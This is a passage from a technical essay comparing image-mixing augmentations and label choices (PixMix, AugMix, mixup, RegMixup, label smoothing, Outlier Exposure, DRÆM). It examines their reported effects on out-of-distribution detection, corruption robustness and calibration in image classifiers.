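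Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these pictures help because of their structural complexity, or degree of organisation. Random noise is maximally complex in another sense, since no description of it is much shorter than a list of its pixels, but it contains no organised shapes. Fractals, whose patterns recur at many scales, are a classic example of structural complexity. The researchers add that fractals share some of the contours and junctions that people may use to recognise natural scenes.

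Some of the PixMix paper's ImageNet results fit the contrast with noise. Training with speckle noise left the detection AUROC at 79.7%, the same as the baseline, while PixMix reached 85.7%. However, Noise2Net, which passes training pictures through a network with randomly perturbed weights, reached 84.8%, and a closely related method fell to 71.7%. These methods differ from PixMix in much more than the pictures they use, so a direct test would run PixMix with pure noise as the mixing set. The paper's comparison of mixing sets doesn't include pure noise.

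### Mixing a photograph with itself

The most informative experiment removes one kind of partner at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the table, corruption error is the average error rate on test pictures with blur, snow, noise and similar damage. Calibration error is the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on those damaged pictures. The AUROC is averaged over seven OOD test sets, three of them synthetic.

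| Partners in the mixing rounds | Detection AUROC | Corruption error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 77.7% | 50.0% | 31.2% |
| Augmented copies of the same photograph | 86.5% | 34.1% | 15.5% |
| Mixing set only | 89.7% | 31.1% | 6.0% |
| Both (full PixMix) | 89.3% | 30.5% | 8.1% |

Mixing a photograph only with altered copies of itself raises the AUROC by 8.8 points over the baseline, three quarters of full PixMix's gain of 11.6, so most of the improvement needs no outside pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues write that leaving out the mixing set severely harms every safety measure, but they are comparing the result with full PixMix, not with the baseline. The outside pictures matter more for calibration, where they cut the remaining error roughly in half. The 0.4-point difference in AUROC between the last two rows is too small to interpret without error bars.

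This result casts doubt on the idea that PixMix improves detection by breaking shortcuts. An altered copy of a cow photograph shows the same cow on the same grass, so grass predicts "cow" just as well after self-mixing as before. Fractals don't break that link either, because they cover cow and grass alike, and any grass still visible comes with the label "cow". Reweighting, by contrast, removes the correlation. PixMix could still make a model rely less on a shortcut if it made fine surface detail harder to read than coarse shape, but the AUROC figures can't show whether that happened.

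How much of the gain comes from the mixing procedure and how much from the outside pictures may also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, AugMix, which also blends altered copies of one photograph, lowered the AUROC from 91.9% to 89.2%, while PixMix raised it to 97.0%. The outside pictures may have mattered more there, though Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report a self-mixing version of PixMix on that dataset. The ImageNet results look more like those on CIFAR-100. AugMix raised the AUROC from 79.7% to 84.2%, and AutoAugment, which searches for good combinations of standard augmentations, raised it to 84.4%. Neither uses outside pictures, and PixMix did only slightly better, at 85.7%.

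### Swapping the mixing set

Hendrycks and colleagues also kept the procedure the same but replaced the fractals and feature visualizations with other image collections. The first row repeats the self-mixing result for comparison.

| Mixing set on CIFAR-100 | Detection AUROC | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| None, augmented copies only | 86.5% | 34.1% |
| Dead Leaves (overlapping squares) | 81.8% | 36.2% |
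| FractalDB (generated black-and-white fractals) | 82.5% | 33.9% |
| StyleGAN (output of an untrained image generator) | 83.7% | 37.3% |
| Spectrum (random images with some statistics of photographs) | 85.8% | 36.1% |
| 300K Random Images (photographs from the internet) | 86.2% | 34.5% |
| Feature visualizations | 88.1% | 30.3% |
| Fractal artworks | 88.9% | 32.3% |
| Fractal artworks and feature visualizations | 89.3% | 30.5% |

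PixMix reaches 86.5% on detection with no mixing set and scores lower with each of the five alternative collections, so badly chosen pictures seem to be worse than none. Even 300,000 real photographs, which gave the best clean accuracy in the comparison, did not improve detection or corruption robustness.

FractalDB's result is the hardest to reconcile with the structural complexity claim. Its images are fractals, yet its AUROC is 6.4 points below that of the fractal artworks and 3.3 points below that of the noise-like Spectrum images. Something other than fractal structure must explain the gap between the two fractal collections, perhaps colour, variety or the taste of the people who curated the artworks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite FractalDB's second place on corruption error, behind their own pictures, as evidence that complexity matters, but the ranking is different for detection. They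 also compare whole collections without measuring how complex each one is, so the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of the collections' other differences.

Feature visualizations come from trained networks, so they might bring in information from those networks' training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by mixing in only visualizations from a ResNet trained on ImageNet itself. The AUROC was 85.1%, compared with 85.3% for fractals alone and 85.7% for the full mixing set, and the corruption error was slightly lower than with the full set. The effect on ImageNet therefore doesn't require information from other training data. The test doesn't settle the question for CIFAR, where visualizations from ImageNet networks do bring in information from a much larger dataset.

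### Repainting the surface

Stylized-ImageNet alters photographs more than PixMix does, because it replaces their surface texture instead of covering it. Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN, a fast form of style transfer, to apply styles from 79,434 paintings at full strength. One network encodes a photograph and a painting as features. AdaIN then adjusts the photograph's features to have the same average and spread as the painting's, and a second network turns the result into a picture.

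They chose AdaIN partly for speed, since slower methods could not have restyled all of ImageNet in a reasonable time. They also wanted to make the training pictures with a different technique from the one used in their shape-against-texture test, because otherwise a network might have passed the test by learning one algorithm's quirks.

This addresses a texture shortcut more directly than PixMix does, because the cow's hide no longer predicts anything when its pattern comes from a random painting. It doesn't change the layout of the scene, so a repainted meadow still has a horizon and a flat foreground. In the PixMix comparison on ImageNet, a network trained on a mixture of ordinary and stylized photographs reached a detection AUROC of 84.8%, 0.9 points below PixMix, with some loss of clean accuracy.

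### Chains and shared transformations

Applying several augmentations in a row is a simple way to get varied pictures, but a long chain soon degrades the image until it no longer resembles a photograph. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues instead run several chains in parallel and average the results, using random positive weights that add up to 1. The mixed pictures can be as varied as those from a long chain but stay closer to the original.

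AugMix penalizes inconsistent predictions across a picture and two augmented versions of it. The penalty grows with the distance of the three predictions from their average, and computing it triples the number of pictures in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues left the penalty out of the PixMix comparisons, citing the extra memory, so the AugMix figures above are for its blending step alone.

LayerMix changes how much the steps vary. In PixMix, every augmentation step picks its operation afresh. With 13 operations and three steps, that makes 2,197 possible sequences. LayerMix draws one operation per training picture and uses it at every step, which leaves 13. If $f_k$ is operation $k$, $x_n$ stands for the input and output of step $n$, and $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over operations, the two schemes have the distributions

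$$p_{\text{independent}} = \prod_n \mathbb{E}_k\big[f_k(x_n)\big] \qquad\qquad p_{\text{LayerMix}} = \mathbb{E}_k\Big[\prod_n f_k(x_n)\Big]$$

On the left the average is inside the product, so each step varies independently, while on the right the steps share one draw. Ahmad and colleagues then add some variety back by augmenting the fractals before mixing. They reason that an augmentation must balance diversity, meaning how far it takes pictures from the original data, against the risk of confusing the network about the label. They report gains in accuracy, robustness, calibration and consistency of predictions.

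### Whole pictures, patches and single pixels

Huang and colleagues write the basic operation of IPMix with a mask $B$ that holds one weight per pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = B \odot x_1 + (1 - B) \odot x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is the photograph, $x_2$ is a fractal and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the pixel-level version, every entry of $B$ has the same random value, so the fractal covers the whole photograph faintly. In the patch-level version, $B$ has that value only inside one patch and is 1 everywhere else. The patch may be a square or a long thin strip, called a scar. IPMix also uses addition, multiplication and random masks that take some pixels from one picture and some from the other.

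Several parallel chains combine this mixing with standard augmentations of the whole image. IPMix then averages their outputs and blends the result with the original photograph. When Huang and colleagues ran the same operations in sequence instead, corruption error on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 28.1% to 27.4%, but calibration error rose from 3.8% to 13.5%.

They also removed one component at a time. The full method had a corruption error of 28.6%, which rose to 30% without the patches, 33% without pixel-level mixing, and 34% without the standard augmentations. The standard augmentations, which use no fractals, therefore helped most. On ImageNet, however, removing pixel-level mixing reduced their measure of anomaly detection the most, though only by one point.

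Huang and colleagues found that changing the mixing set in their procedure had little effect on corruption error, which stayed between 28.4% and 29.2% for six collections, including PixMix's own pictures, FractalDB and Dead Leaves. RCDB, a set of computer-generated contours, gave the lowest error. In PixMix, the same kind of swap raised the error from about 30% to as much as 37%. If pictures that do badly in one procedure do well in another, the usefulness of a mixing set can't depend on its structural complexity alone. A more varied procedure may supply what the simpler pictures lack. Huang and colleagues didn't measure detection in this experiment, so the PixMix comparison is still the only direct evidence on which pictures help a detector.

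### Patterns from a formula

The fractals in PixMix belong to the artists who made them, and the collection is hard to enlarge. *MoireDB* avoids both problems by generating its pictures. Each one starts from concentric rings whose brightness varies with the distance $r$ from a random centre as $\cos(\nu \pi r)$. The random frequency $\nu$ lies between 0.01 and 0.05, so neighbouring bright rings are 200 to 40 pixels apart in a picture 512 pixels wide. The program overlays up to three such patterns. They produce moiré fringes where they cross, like the wavy bands that appear when two fine meshes overlap.

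The experiment began with a hunch that pictures related to optical illusions would make networks more robust. It followed the PixMix procedure and used 14,230 moiré pictures, the same as the number of fractals.

| Test | Fractal artworks | Feature visualizations | Moiré patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruption error | 10.8% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100, corruption error | 33.3% | 30.3% | 30.9% |
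| CIFAR-10, error under attack | 82.0% | 78.6% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100, error under attack | 93.2% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

Moiré patterns did better than the fractals on corrupted pictures in both collections. According to the paper's text, they also did better than every other set, but its table shows a lower error for feature visualizations on CIFAR-100. Moiré patterns did worse than both original sources against adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to fool the network.

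The results by type of damage are more useful than the averages, because someone who knows what damage to expect from a camera could choose which pictures to mix in accordingly. On CIFAR-100, moiré patterns gave the lowest error on glass blur (39.8%, against 60.4% for fractals) and on pixelated pictures (28.0%, against 37.7%). Feature visualizations were better with every kind of random noise, and fractals were better than moiré patterns with heavy JPEG compression.

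The evidence on structural complexity is also mixed. A few overlapping sets of rings are simple to describe and have little of the variety of a fractal artwork, but they protect against corruption about as well. The experiments covered only corruption and attacks, so we don't know whether the rings help a detector. They may not, because FractalDB came close to the artworks on corruption error but fell far behind on detection.

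### Putting the fractal on the object

Later methods also generate new content or choose where the fractal goes. *DiffuseMix* (Islam, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) first uses an image-editing model to restyle the photograph, with short prompts such as "snowy", "sunset" or "mosaic". It then joins half of the original to the opposite half of the restyled version and blends a fractal over the whole picture with a fixed weight of 0.20.

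In their ablation on a collection of car photographs, fractals improved accuracy only slightly. They raised it from 85.5% to 86.7% when added to ordinary training, and from 90.6% to 91.3% when added to the half-and-half pictures. These figures cover only the recognition of known classes, so the effect on detection could be larger or smaller.

*S²-FracMix* selects salient patches for its fractals, meaning the parts of a photograph that stand out from their surroundings. *InstructMixup* extends the method with generated edits. For each training photograph, the procedure works as follows:

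1. A simple algorithm marks the salient pixels, without using a trained network.
2. The program crops random patches at a half and a quarter of the photograph's width and height, and keeps those with enough salient pixels.
3. It fetches an edited version of each patch, which an image-editing model prepared before training. A separate classifier has already removed edits that no longer look like the right class.
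4. It blends a fractal into the patch with a weight of 0.20, rotates the salient part by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest.
5. It enlarges the patches to full size and averages them with the original photograph. The original's share is a random number between 0 and 1.

The last step makes the fractal faint. Its average share is 10% (half of 0.20), compared with 25% in a single PixMix round at β = 3. On the car photographs, accuracy was 93.0% with fractals on the salient patches, half a point higher than the 92.5% with fractals over the whole picture.

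Placing the fractal on the salient part of the picture is questionable if the aim is to reduce reliance on shortcuts. In a photograph of a cow on grass, the salient part is usually the cow. The method makes the cow harder to recognize and, by design, keeps the grass close to the original, so the grass remains a reliable cue. The blurring in step 4 has the opposite effect, because it removes some of the background's texture. The InstructMixup experiments cover accuracy, corruption, calibration and transfer to other tasks, but they don't test OOD detection or swap the backgrounds, so nobody knows which effect is stronger. A user who suspects a background shortcut would do better to disturb the background or the whole picture.

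### Settings, software and licences

The first decision is whether to use outside pictures. Self-mixing requires no extra pictures to license or store, and it accounts for most of the detection gain on CIFAR-100. A network trained with self-mixing is therefore a sensible control for one trained with the full mixing set, and the outside pictures are worth keeping only if the second network detects unfamiliar inputs better. Among the outside pictures, fractal artworks alone come within half a point of the full mixing set's AUROC on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Feature visualizations are the better choice when corruption is the main concern.

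Mixing may not require many pictures. In InstructMixup, accuracy stopped improving at around 500 fractals. However, that method uses fractals more sparingly than PixMix, and the test didn't include out-of-distribution detection.

The settings $k$ and β make little difference to corruption robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues tried nine combinations on CIFAR-100, and corruption error ranged only from 30.5% to 31.6%. Raising $k$ from 2 to 4 lowered it by 0.6 to 0.8 points at every β. They used β = 3 for CIFAR and slightly weaker mixing, β = 4, for ImageNet. They reported no detection results for these combinations. Tuning the settings for detection requires a validation set of OOD pictures separate from the final test, or the reported AUROC will be too optimistic.

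Software versions differ in ways that change the method. The pytorch-ood code lists 13 standard augmentations from the original release but implements only five. Its default normalisation also subtracts 1 from every pixel value, so the user must supply the dataset's mean and spread. The training commands in Hendrycks and colleagues' repository include an "all-ops" flag. The original list contains brightness and contrast changes, which are also among the 15 corruptions in the standard ImageNet robustness test. Anyone who reports results on that test should leave those two out of training, as Huang and colleagues did for IPMix, or disclose the overlap.

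According to pytorch-ood, the PixMix repository has an MIT licence, though some files carry an Apache 2.0 notice. Both licences allow commercial use of the code, but neither grants rights to fractals that other artists drew. The repository offers the mixing set for download, but MoireDB describes commercial use of the set as questionable because copyright protects some of the artworks. Huang and colleagues avoided this issue by generating their own fractals. Users can also compute feature visualizations from a network they have trained. This takes extra computing time, but in the ImageNet experiment, visualizations from a single type of network came within 0.6 points of the full mixing set's AUROC.

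## Choosing the label for a mixed image

PixMix keeps the original label when it mixes a training photograph with a fractal, so a cow half covered by a fractal is still labeled "cow". Mixup blends two training photographs and blends their labels in the same proportion. Outlier methods train the network to give no class a high probability for a strange picture.

All three fit one formula. If $t_i$ is the target probability for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the network's probability, the cross-entropy loss and its slope with respect to the logit $z_i$ are

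$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} t_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the targets. The slope shows which way a training step pushes each logit: up if the class's probability is below its target, down if it is above. For the classifier with the classes cow, camel and ship, the targets could be:

| Method | Training picture | Cow | Camel | Ship |
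|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept label | Cow under a fractal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing | Cow | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Mixup | 70% cow, 30% ship | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| MixOE | 70% cow, 30% outlier | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | Outlier alone | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

These targets apply only to the training images. How the network treats a bicycle depends on how it generalises, so we can't tell from the formula which label gives the best detector.

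### Keeping the original label

If the mixed image keeps the label "cow", the loss is $-\ln p_{\text{cow}}$ no matter how much of the cow the fractal covers. This probability is always below 1, so every training step raises the cow logit further. The network may therefore become confident about unusual images in general.

In *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022) raise the worry that augmentation in general can make a picture of a known class resemble an unknown one. Open-set recognition is a form of OOD detection in which the known and unknown classes come from the same dataset, for instance six digits to recognise and four to reject. In an extreme case, a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network trained on upside-down sixes labelled "6" will probably accept nines as sixes.

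To measure how strange an augmentation makes pictures, they trained a network without augmentation and compared its loss on altered and original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the loss on altered pictures was 382 times the loss on the originals with Cutout, 5,030 times with AutoAugment, 8,371 times with rotation and 21,286 times with mixup. They then trained a small vision transformer with different augmentations and used MSP to detect the unknown classes. The table gives AUROC.

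| Augmentation | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 98.5% | 94.2% | 76.8% |
| AutoAugment | 98.0% | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| Flips and rotations | 95.7% | 89.9% | 74.6% |
| AutoAugment, flips and rotations | 94.6% | 86.6% | 79.5% |

Adding flips and rotations to AutoAugment made detection worse on all three datasets, as feared, by nearly 8 points on house numbers. But Cutout, the mildest alteration, did 5 points worse than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and Rohban attribute this to overfitting, because a network needs varied pictures to learn the known classes well and Cutout adds too little variety. They recommend AutoAugment or RandAugment, a similar method, as a compromise. They didn't train on fractal mixtures, so their results may not apply to PixMix.

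In practice PixMix improved detection, which Hendrycks and colleagues call surprising but don't explain.

One possible explanation starts from which labels the strange content appears with. An upside-down 6 always has the label "6", whereas PixMix lays the same fractal over cows, camels and ships. Suppose a fractal hides the photograph completely. If the classes are equally common, the average loss is then

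$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\ln p_{\text{cow}} + \ln p_{\text{camel}} + \ln p_{\text{ship}}\right)$$

which is lowest when each probability is one third. On average, then, the kept label trains the network to be uncertain about a bare fractal, just as Outlier Exposure would. This is a conjecture, and PixMix rarely hides a photograph completely. It also offers no help with the empty meadow, since grass still appears mostly with cows.

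The two sets of results also come from different tests. The PixMix comparison includes synthetic noise and textures, while the open-set experiments hold out classes from the training dataset. On near-OOD tests in OpenOOD v1.5, PixMix with MSP gained slightly on ImageNet and lost slightly on a 200-class subset, so the conflict may persist for the hardest inputs.

### Blending two labels

Mixup draws two training examples and a random weight $\lambda$, and applies the weight to both pictures and labels:

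$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another instead of averaging the two, but it uses the same rule for the labels, with $\lambda$ as the share of pixels left from the first image. If a patch from a ship image covers 30% of a cow image, the target is 0.7 for cow and 0.3 for ship. With either method, the network learns to divide its probability between two known classes, and it never trains on an image whose correct label is "none of these".

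Both methods did worse than PixMix in the detection tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and mixup did worse than ordinary training on every dataset:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| CutMix | 92.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |

On CIFAR-100, mixup also cut the calibration error on corrupted images from 31.2% to 13.0%. So a network can become less overconfident and still get worse at ranking familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

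In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to how people use mixup in practice. Accuracy is usually best with a small $\alpha$, around 0.2, so one picture dominates most blends, but the network almost never trains on a completely unmixed picture with its full label. It learns to make slightly less confident predictions on all inputs, and the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs move closer together.

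Their remedy, RegMixup, adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

$$L = \text{CE}(p(x_1), y_1) + \eta\,\text{CE}(p(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $\eta = 1$ works well. With unmixed pictures back in training, the best $\alpha$ rises to 10 or 20, which makes most blends close to half and half. The network learns to be confident about clear pictures and unsure about heavily blended ones. On CIFAR-10, Pinto and colleagues report:

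| Test | Standard | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 76.6% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 as OOD | 88.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| AUROC, house numbers as OOD | 96.0% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| AUROC, Tiny ImageNet as OOD | 86.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

Mixup improved accuracy and corruption robustness but worsened out-of-distribution detection, so someone who checks only the first two measures would miss the harm.

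### How softer labels shrink the largest logit

The same damage turns up in pretrained models that many people download. Torchvision, a widely used library of vision models, offers older (v1) and newer (v2) weights for the same architectures. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the newer weights classify better but detect OOD inputs worse. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

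| Measure | v1 | v2 | v2, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| AUROC, largest logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| AUROC, ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% |
| AUROC, KNN | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

The largest logit, before the softmax, serves as a detection score here. ASH reshapes the network's internal features before the network computes the logits. With the v2 weights, ASH performed little better than guessing. The performance of KNN, which does not use the logits, hardly changed.

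To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks on 200 ImageNet classes and added one ingredient of the newer recipe at a time. Longer training made little difference, as did random erasing and TrivialAugment, two augmentations that alter only the picture. Mixup lowered the AUROC of the largest logit from 87.0% to 84.0% while clean accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.9%. Label smoothing, which changes only the label, also caused a large drop in AUROC.

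Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes:

$$t = (1-\beta)\,y + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

With label smoothing of $\beta = 0.1$ and three classes, the target for the correct class is 0.933. The image of a cow on grass has logits of 6, 2 and 1, so its predicted probability for cow is already 0.976. Under the ordinary label, the slope of the loss with respect to the cow logit is 0.976 − 1 = −0.024, so the next training step raises the logit. Under the smoothed label, the slope is 0.976 − 0.933 = +0.043, so the next step lowers it. Mixup has a similar effect because its targets are also below 1.

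Lower logits needn't harm detection. If every largest logit fell by 40%, the ranking of the pictures, and so the AUROC, would stay the same. The harm comes from uneven shrinkage. Take three familiar pictures with largest logits of 10, 8 and 6, and three OOD pictures with 7, 5 and 3. The familiar picture scores higher in eight of nine pairs, an AUROC of 89%. Now let the familiar logits fall by 40% and the OOD logits by 20%:

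| Pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 4.8, 3.6 |
| OOD | 7, 5, 3 | 5.6, 4, 2.4 |
| AUROC | 89% | 67% |

A familiar picture now scores higher only if its original logit was more than a third larger than the OOD picture's (0.8/0.6 = 1.33). Xiong and colleagues prove more generally that, when logits are positive, the AUROC can't rise if familiar inputs lose a larger fraction of their largest logit than OOD inputs do. They also prove that both kinds of label hold the largest logit down during training. They show only by measurement that familiar inputs lose the larger fraction. This is plausible, since training acts directly on the logits of familiar pictures and affects those of OOD pictures only indirectly.

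AugDelete, which retrains only the last layer on unmixed images with ordinary labels, repaired most of the damage to the logit-based scores in the ResNet-50 table. A tenth of the training images was enough for a significant improvement. AugDelete does not change the features, so KNN stayed at 79.9%.

Xiong and colleagues also tested RegMixup when training new models on the 200 classes. It removed mixup's harm but did no better than ordinary training (both had an AUROC of 87.0%), a weaker result than on CIFAR-10. They then added a loss term that directly separates mixed from unmixed pictures. For a half-and-half blend, it trains the network so that the summed exponentials of the logits are half as large as for the unmixed picture. This raised the AUROC to 87.7%, with clean accuracy at 87.3%. Blending therefore need not harm detection, provided the network learns to score the blends lower.

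### Marking pictures as unfamiliar

Outlier Exposure adds a collection of pictures that belong to none of the classes, the outliers, and gives every class the same target on them. For a training picture $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + 0.5\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln p_j(x')\right)$$

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* sets the weight to 0.5 in its image experiments. For the empty meadow as an outlier, with logits of 5.0, 1.5 and 0.8, the term in brackets is 2.61. The term reaches its minimum of 1.10 when the probabilities are equal, so training pulls the three logits together.

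Of these labels, this one acts most directly on a known shortcut. In the earlier two-class model, an empty meadow has $z = 3$ because the background has a weight of 3. An even split between cow and camel requires $z = 0$, which the network can reach only by giving the background no weight. Someone who knows that grass is the shortcut could therefore use photographs of empty meadows as outliers instead of random fractals, which wouldn't have this effect.

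With outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small web pictures, the original experiments raised the AUROC of MSP from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Using training pictures with added noise as outliers didn't work, because the network memorised the noise pattern as a shortcut and detected other unfamiliar inputs no better than before. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A set of 50,000 pictures did almost as well as the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

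The original paper concludes that training outliers need not resemble the test inputs. For example, its house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis after training on outliers from natural photographs. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that outliers help mainly when they resemble the test inputs. Their training outliers and test inputs had no classes in common. The table gives AUROC for three training datasets, the last of which is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

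| Test | Standard training, MSP | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.03% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.27% | 88.30% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.34% | 84.84% |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.13% | 89.02% |

The results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 fit their view. For CIFAR-100, the training outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets both came from ImageNet, and the gain was twice as large on near-OOD as on far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet-200, far-OOD detection got worse. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, because Outlier Exposure improved detection by 5 points even on digits, textures and scenes. The method may have worked more broadly in the original paper partly because its outliers came from a huge web collection, which probably contains images similar to almost any test image.

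### Mixing in outliers

Ordinary outliers are often too easy to tell apart from familiar pictures. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) held out some classes of birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft from training and tested whether detectors could spot them. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, most methods caught around 80% or more of the pictures from a different dataset, but fewer than 30% of the pictures from held-out classes on three of the four datasets. Training with outliers barely helped. In the network's feature space, the held-out birds lay close to the familiar ones, while the outliers lay farther away.

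Their method, MixOE, fills the gap by blending familiar pictures with outliers, using either the mixup or the CutMix operation. The label fades with the picture:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}, \qquad \text{target confidence} = \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class a probability of $1/K$. In the MixOE paper's fine-grained tests, MixOE matched or beat the other methods. In OpenOOD v1.5, it reached 88.73% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD inputs. This was 0.7 points above the MSP baseline, a difference within the variation between MixOE's training runs. Plain Outlier Exposure scored 6 points higher than MixOE with the same outliers. MixOE's advantage may be limited to classes that differ in small details, such as bird species.

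MixOE and PixMix can produce nearly the same picture, such as a cow under a faint pattern, but assign it different targets. PixMix trains the network to be fully confident that the picture shows a cow, while MixOE lowers the target confidence as the pattern gets stronger. If the pattern looks like fog or dirt on the lens, MixOE could teach a detector to reject cows that the classifier still recognises.

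### When the pasted texture is the defect

In industrial inspection, rejecting the altered picture is the whole aim. A factory has many photographs of good products and few of defective ones, so Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, make artificial defects. They generate a blotchy random mask $M$, take a picture $A$ from a collection of textures, and blend it into the photograph $I$ inside the mask:

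$$I_a = (1-M)\odot I + (1-\beta)(M \odot I) + \beta(M \odot A)$$

The opacity $\beta$ varies between 0.1 and 1. If a product pixel is 0.6, the texture pixel is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the result is 0.4 inside the mask and 0.6 outside. The mask is the label, so every pixel counts as either normal or defective.

One network learns to restore the original image. A second network compares the restored image with the input and marks the defective pixels. The highest value in the smoothed defect map is the score for the whole image. On MVTec, a benchmark of 15 kinds of products and surfaces, the AUROC was 98.0%, compared with 95.5% for the best earlier method.

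The textures didn't need to look like real defects. Photographs from ImageNet gave an AUROC of 97.9%, and patches of plain colour gave 96.2%, although they made the defects harder to locate. Fewer than ten textures were enough if the program also varied their appearance. Removing the restoring network had a larger effect, lowering the AUROC to 93.9%, because the remaining network overfitted to the artificial defects. *DSR* (Zavrtanik et al., 2022) goes further and creates the defects in a network's feature space, which makes their appearance harder to memorise.

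Pasted textures imitate missing parts poorly. Zavrtanik and colleagues report that DRÆM marked only a small area where someone had cut a transistor's lead, because the background visible in the gap also appears in normal photographs. The textures come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which is also a standard OOD test set, so anyone who trains a classifier on it must leave it out of the evaluation.

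### Matching the label to the use

A useful test for choosing the label is what the classifier should answer if it received the mixed image in deployment. A cow mixed with a pattern should keep the label "cow" if the pattern represents snow, dirt or an odd drawing style, because the classifier should still recognize the cow. Keeping the label is the right default for texture mixing, and the PixMix results support it for both corruption robustness and far-OOD detection. It is riskier when an alteration can make one class look like another, as with rotated digits.

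If the system should reject the altered picture, as on an inspection line, the label should mark it as unfamiliar. For a classifier, whole outliers are a safer choice than blended ones unless the unknown classes differ from the known ones only in detail. The outliers should be varied and include pictures like those the system will meet. They don't replace texture mixing for robustness to corruption. In the PixMix comparison, corruption error on CIFAR-100 was 51.5% with Outlier Exposure, slightly above the baseline of 50.0%. A user who needs both outlier detection and robustness to corruption could keep the "cow" label on fractal-covered cows and give empty meadows a target spread evenly across the classes. The two targets don't conflict, but the combination still needs testing because none of the experiments described here used both.

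Blended labels suit a user who mainly wants accuracy on known classes. If the model must also detect unfamiliar inputs, RegMixup is a better starting point than mixup, and label smoothing is best left out. If a downloaded model was trained with both mixup and label smoothing, retraining its last layer can repair its detection with little compute.

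## Reading the reported gains in detection

Hendrycks and colleagues report that PixMix improves detection on all three image collections they tested. The table gives the average AUROC over seven OOD test sets. A dash marks a method they didn't test on that collection.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| AugMix | 89.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
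| Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary photographs | – | – | 84.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.4% | 90.3% | – |
| PixMix | 97.0% | 89.3% | 85.7% |

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one OOD picture, in which the familiar picture scores higher, so the other pairs are mistakes. PixMix cuts these mistakes from 8.1% of pairs to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, from 22.3% to 10.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 20.3% to 14.3% on ImageNet. It removes well over half the mistakes on CIFAR-10 but only about 30% on ImageNet, whose photographs are much closer to those in ordinary use.

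Outlier Exposure outperforms PixMix on both CIFAR datasets, by 1.4 and 1.0 points. On ImageNet, PixMix only slightly outperforms stylized training and AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so these differences could partly be due to chance.

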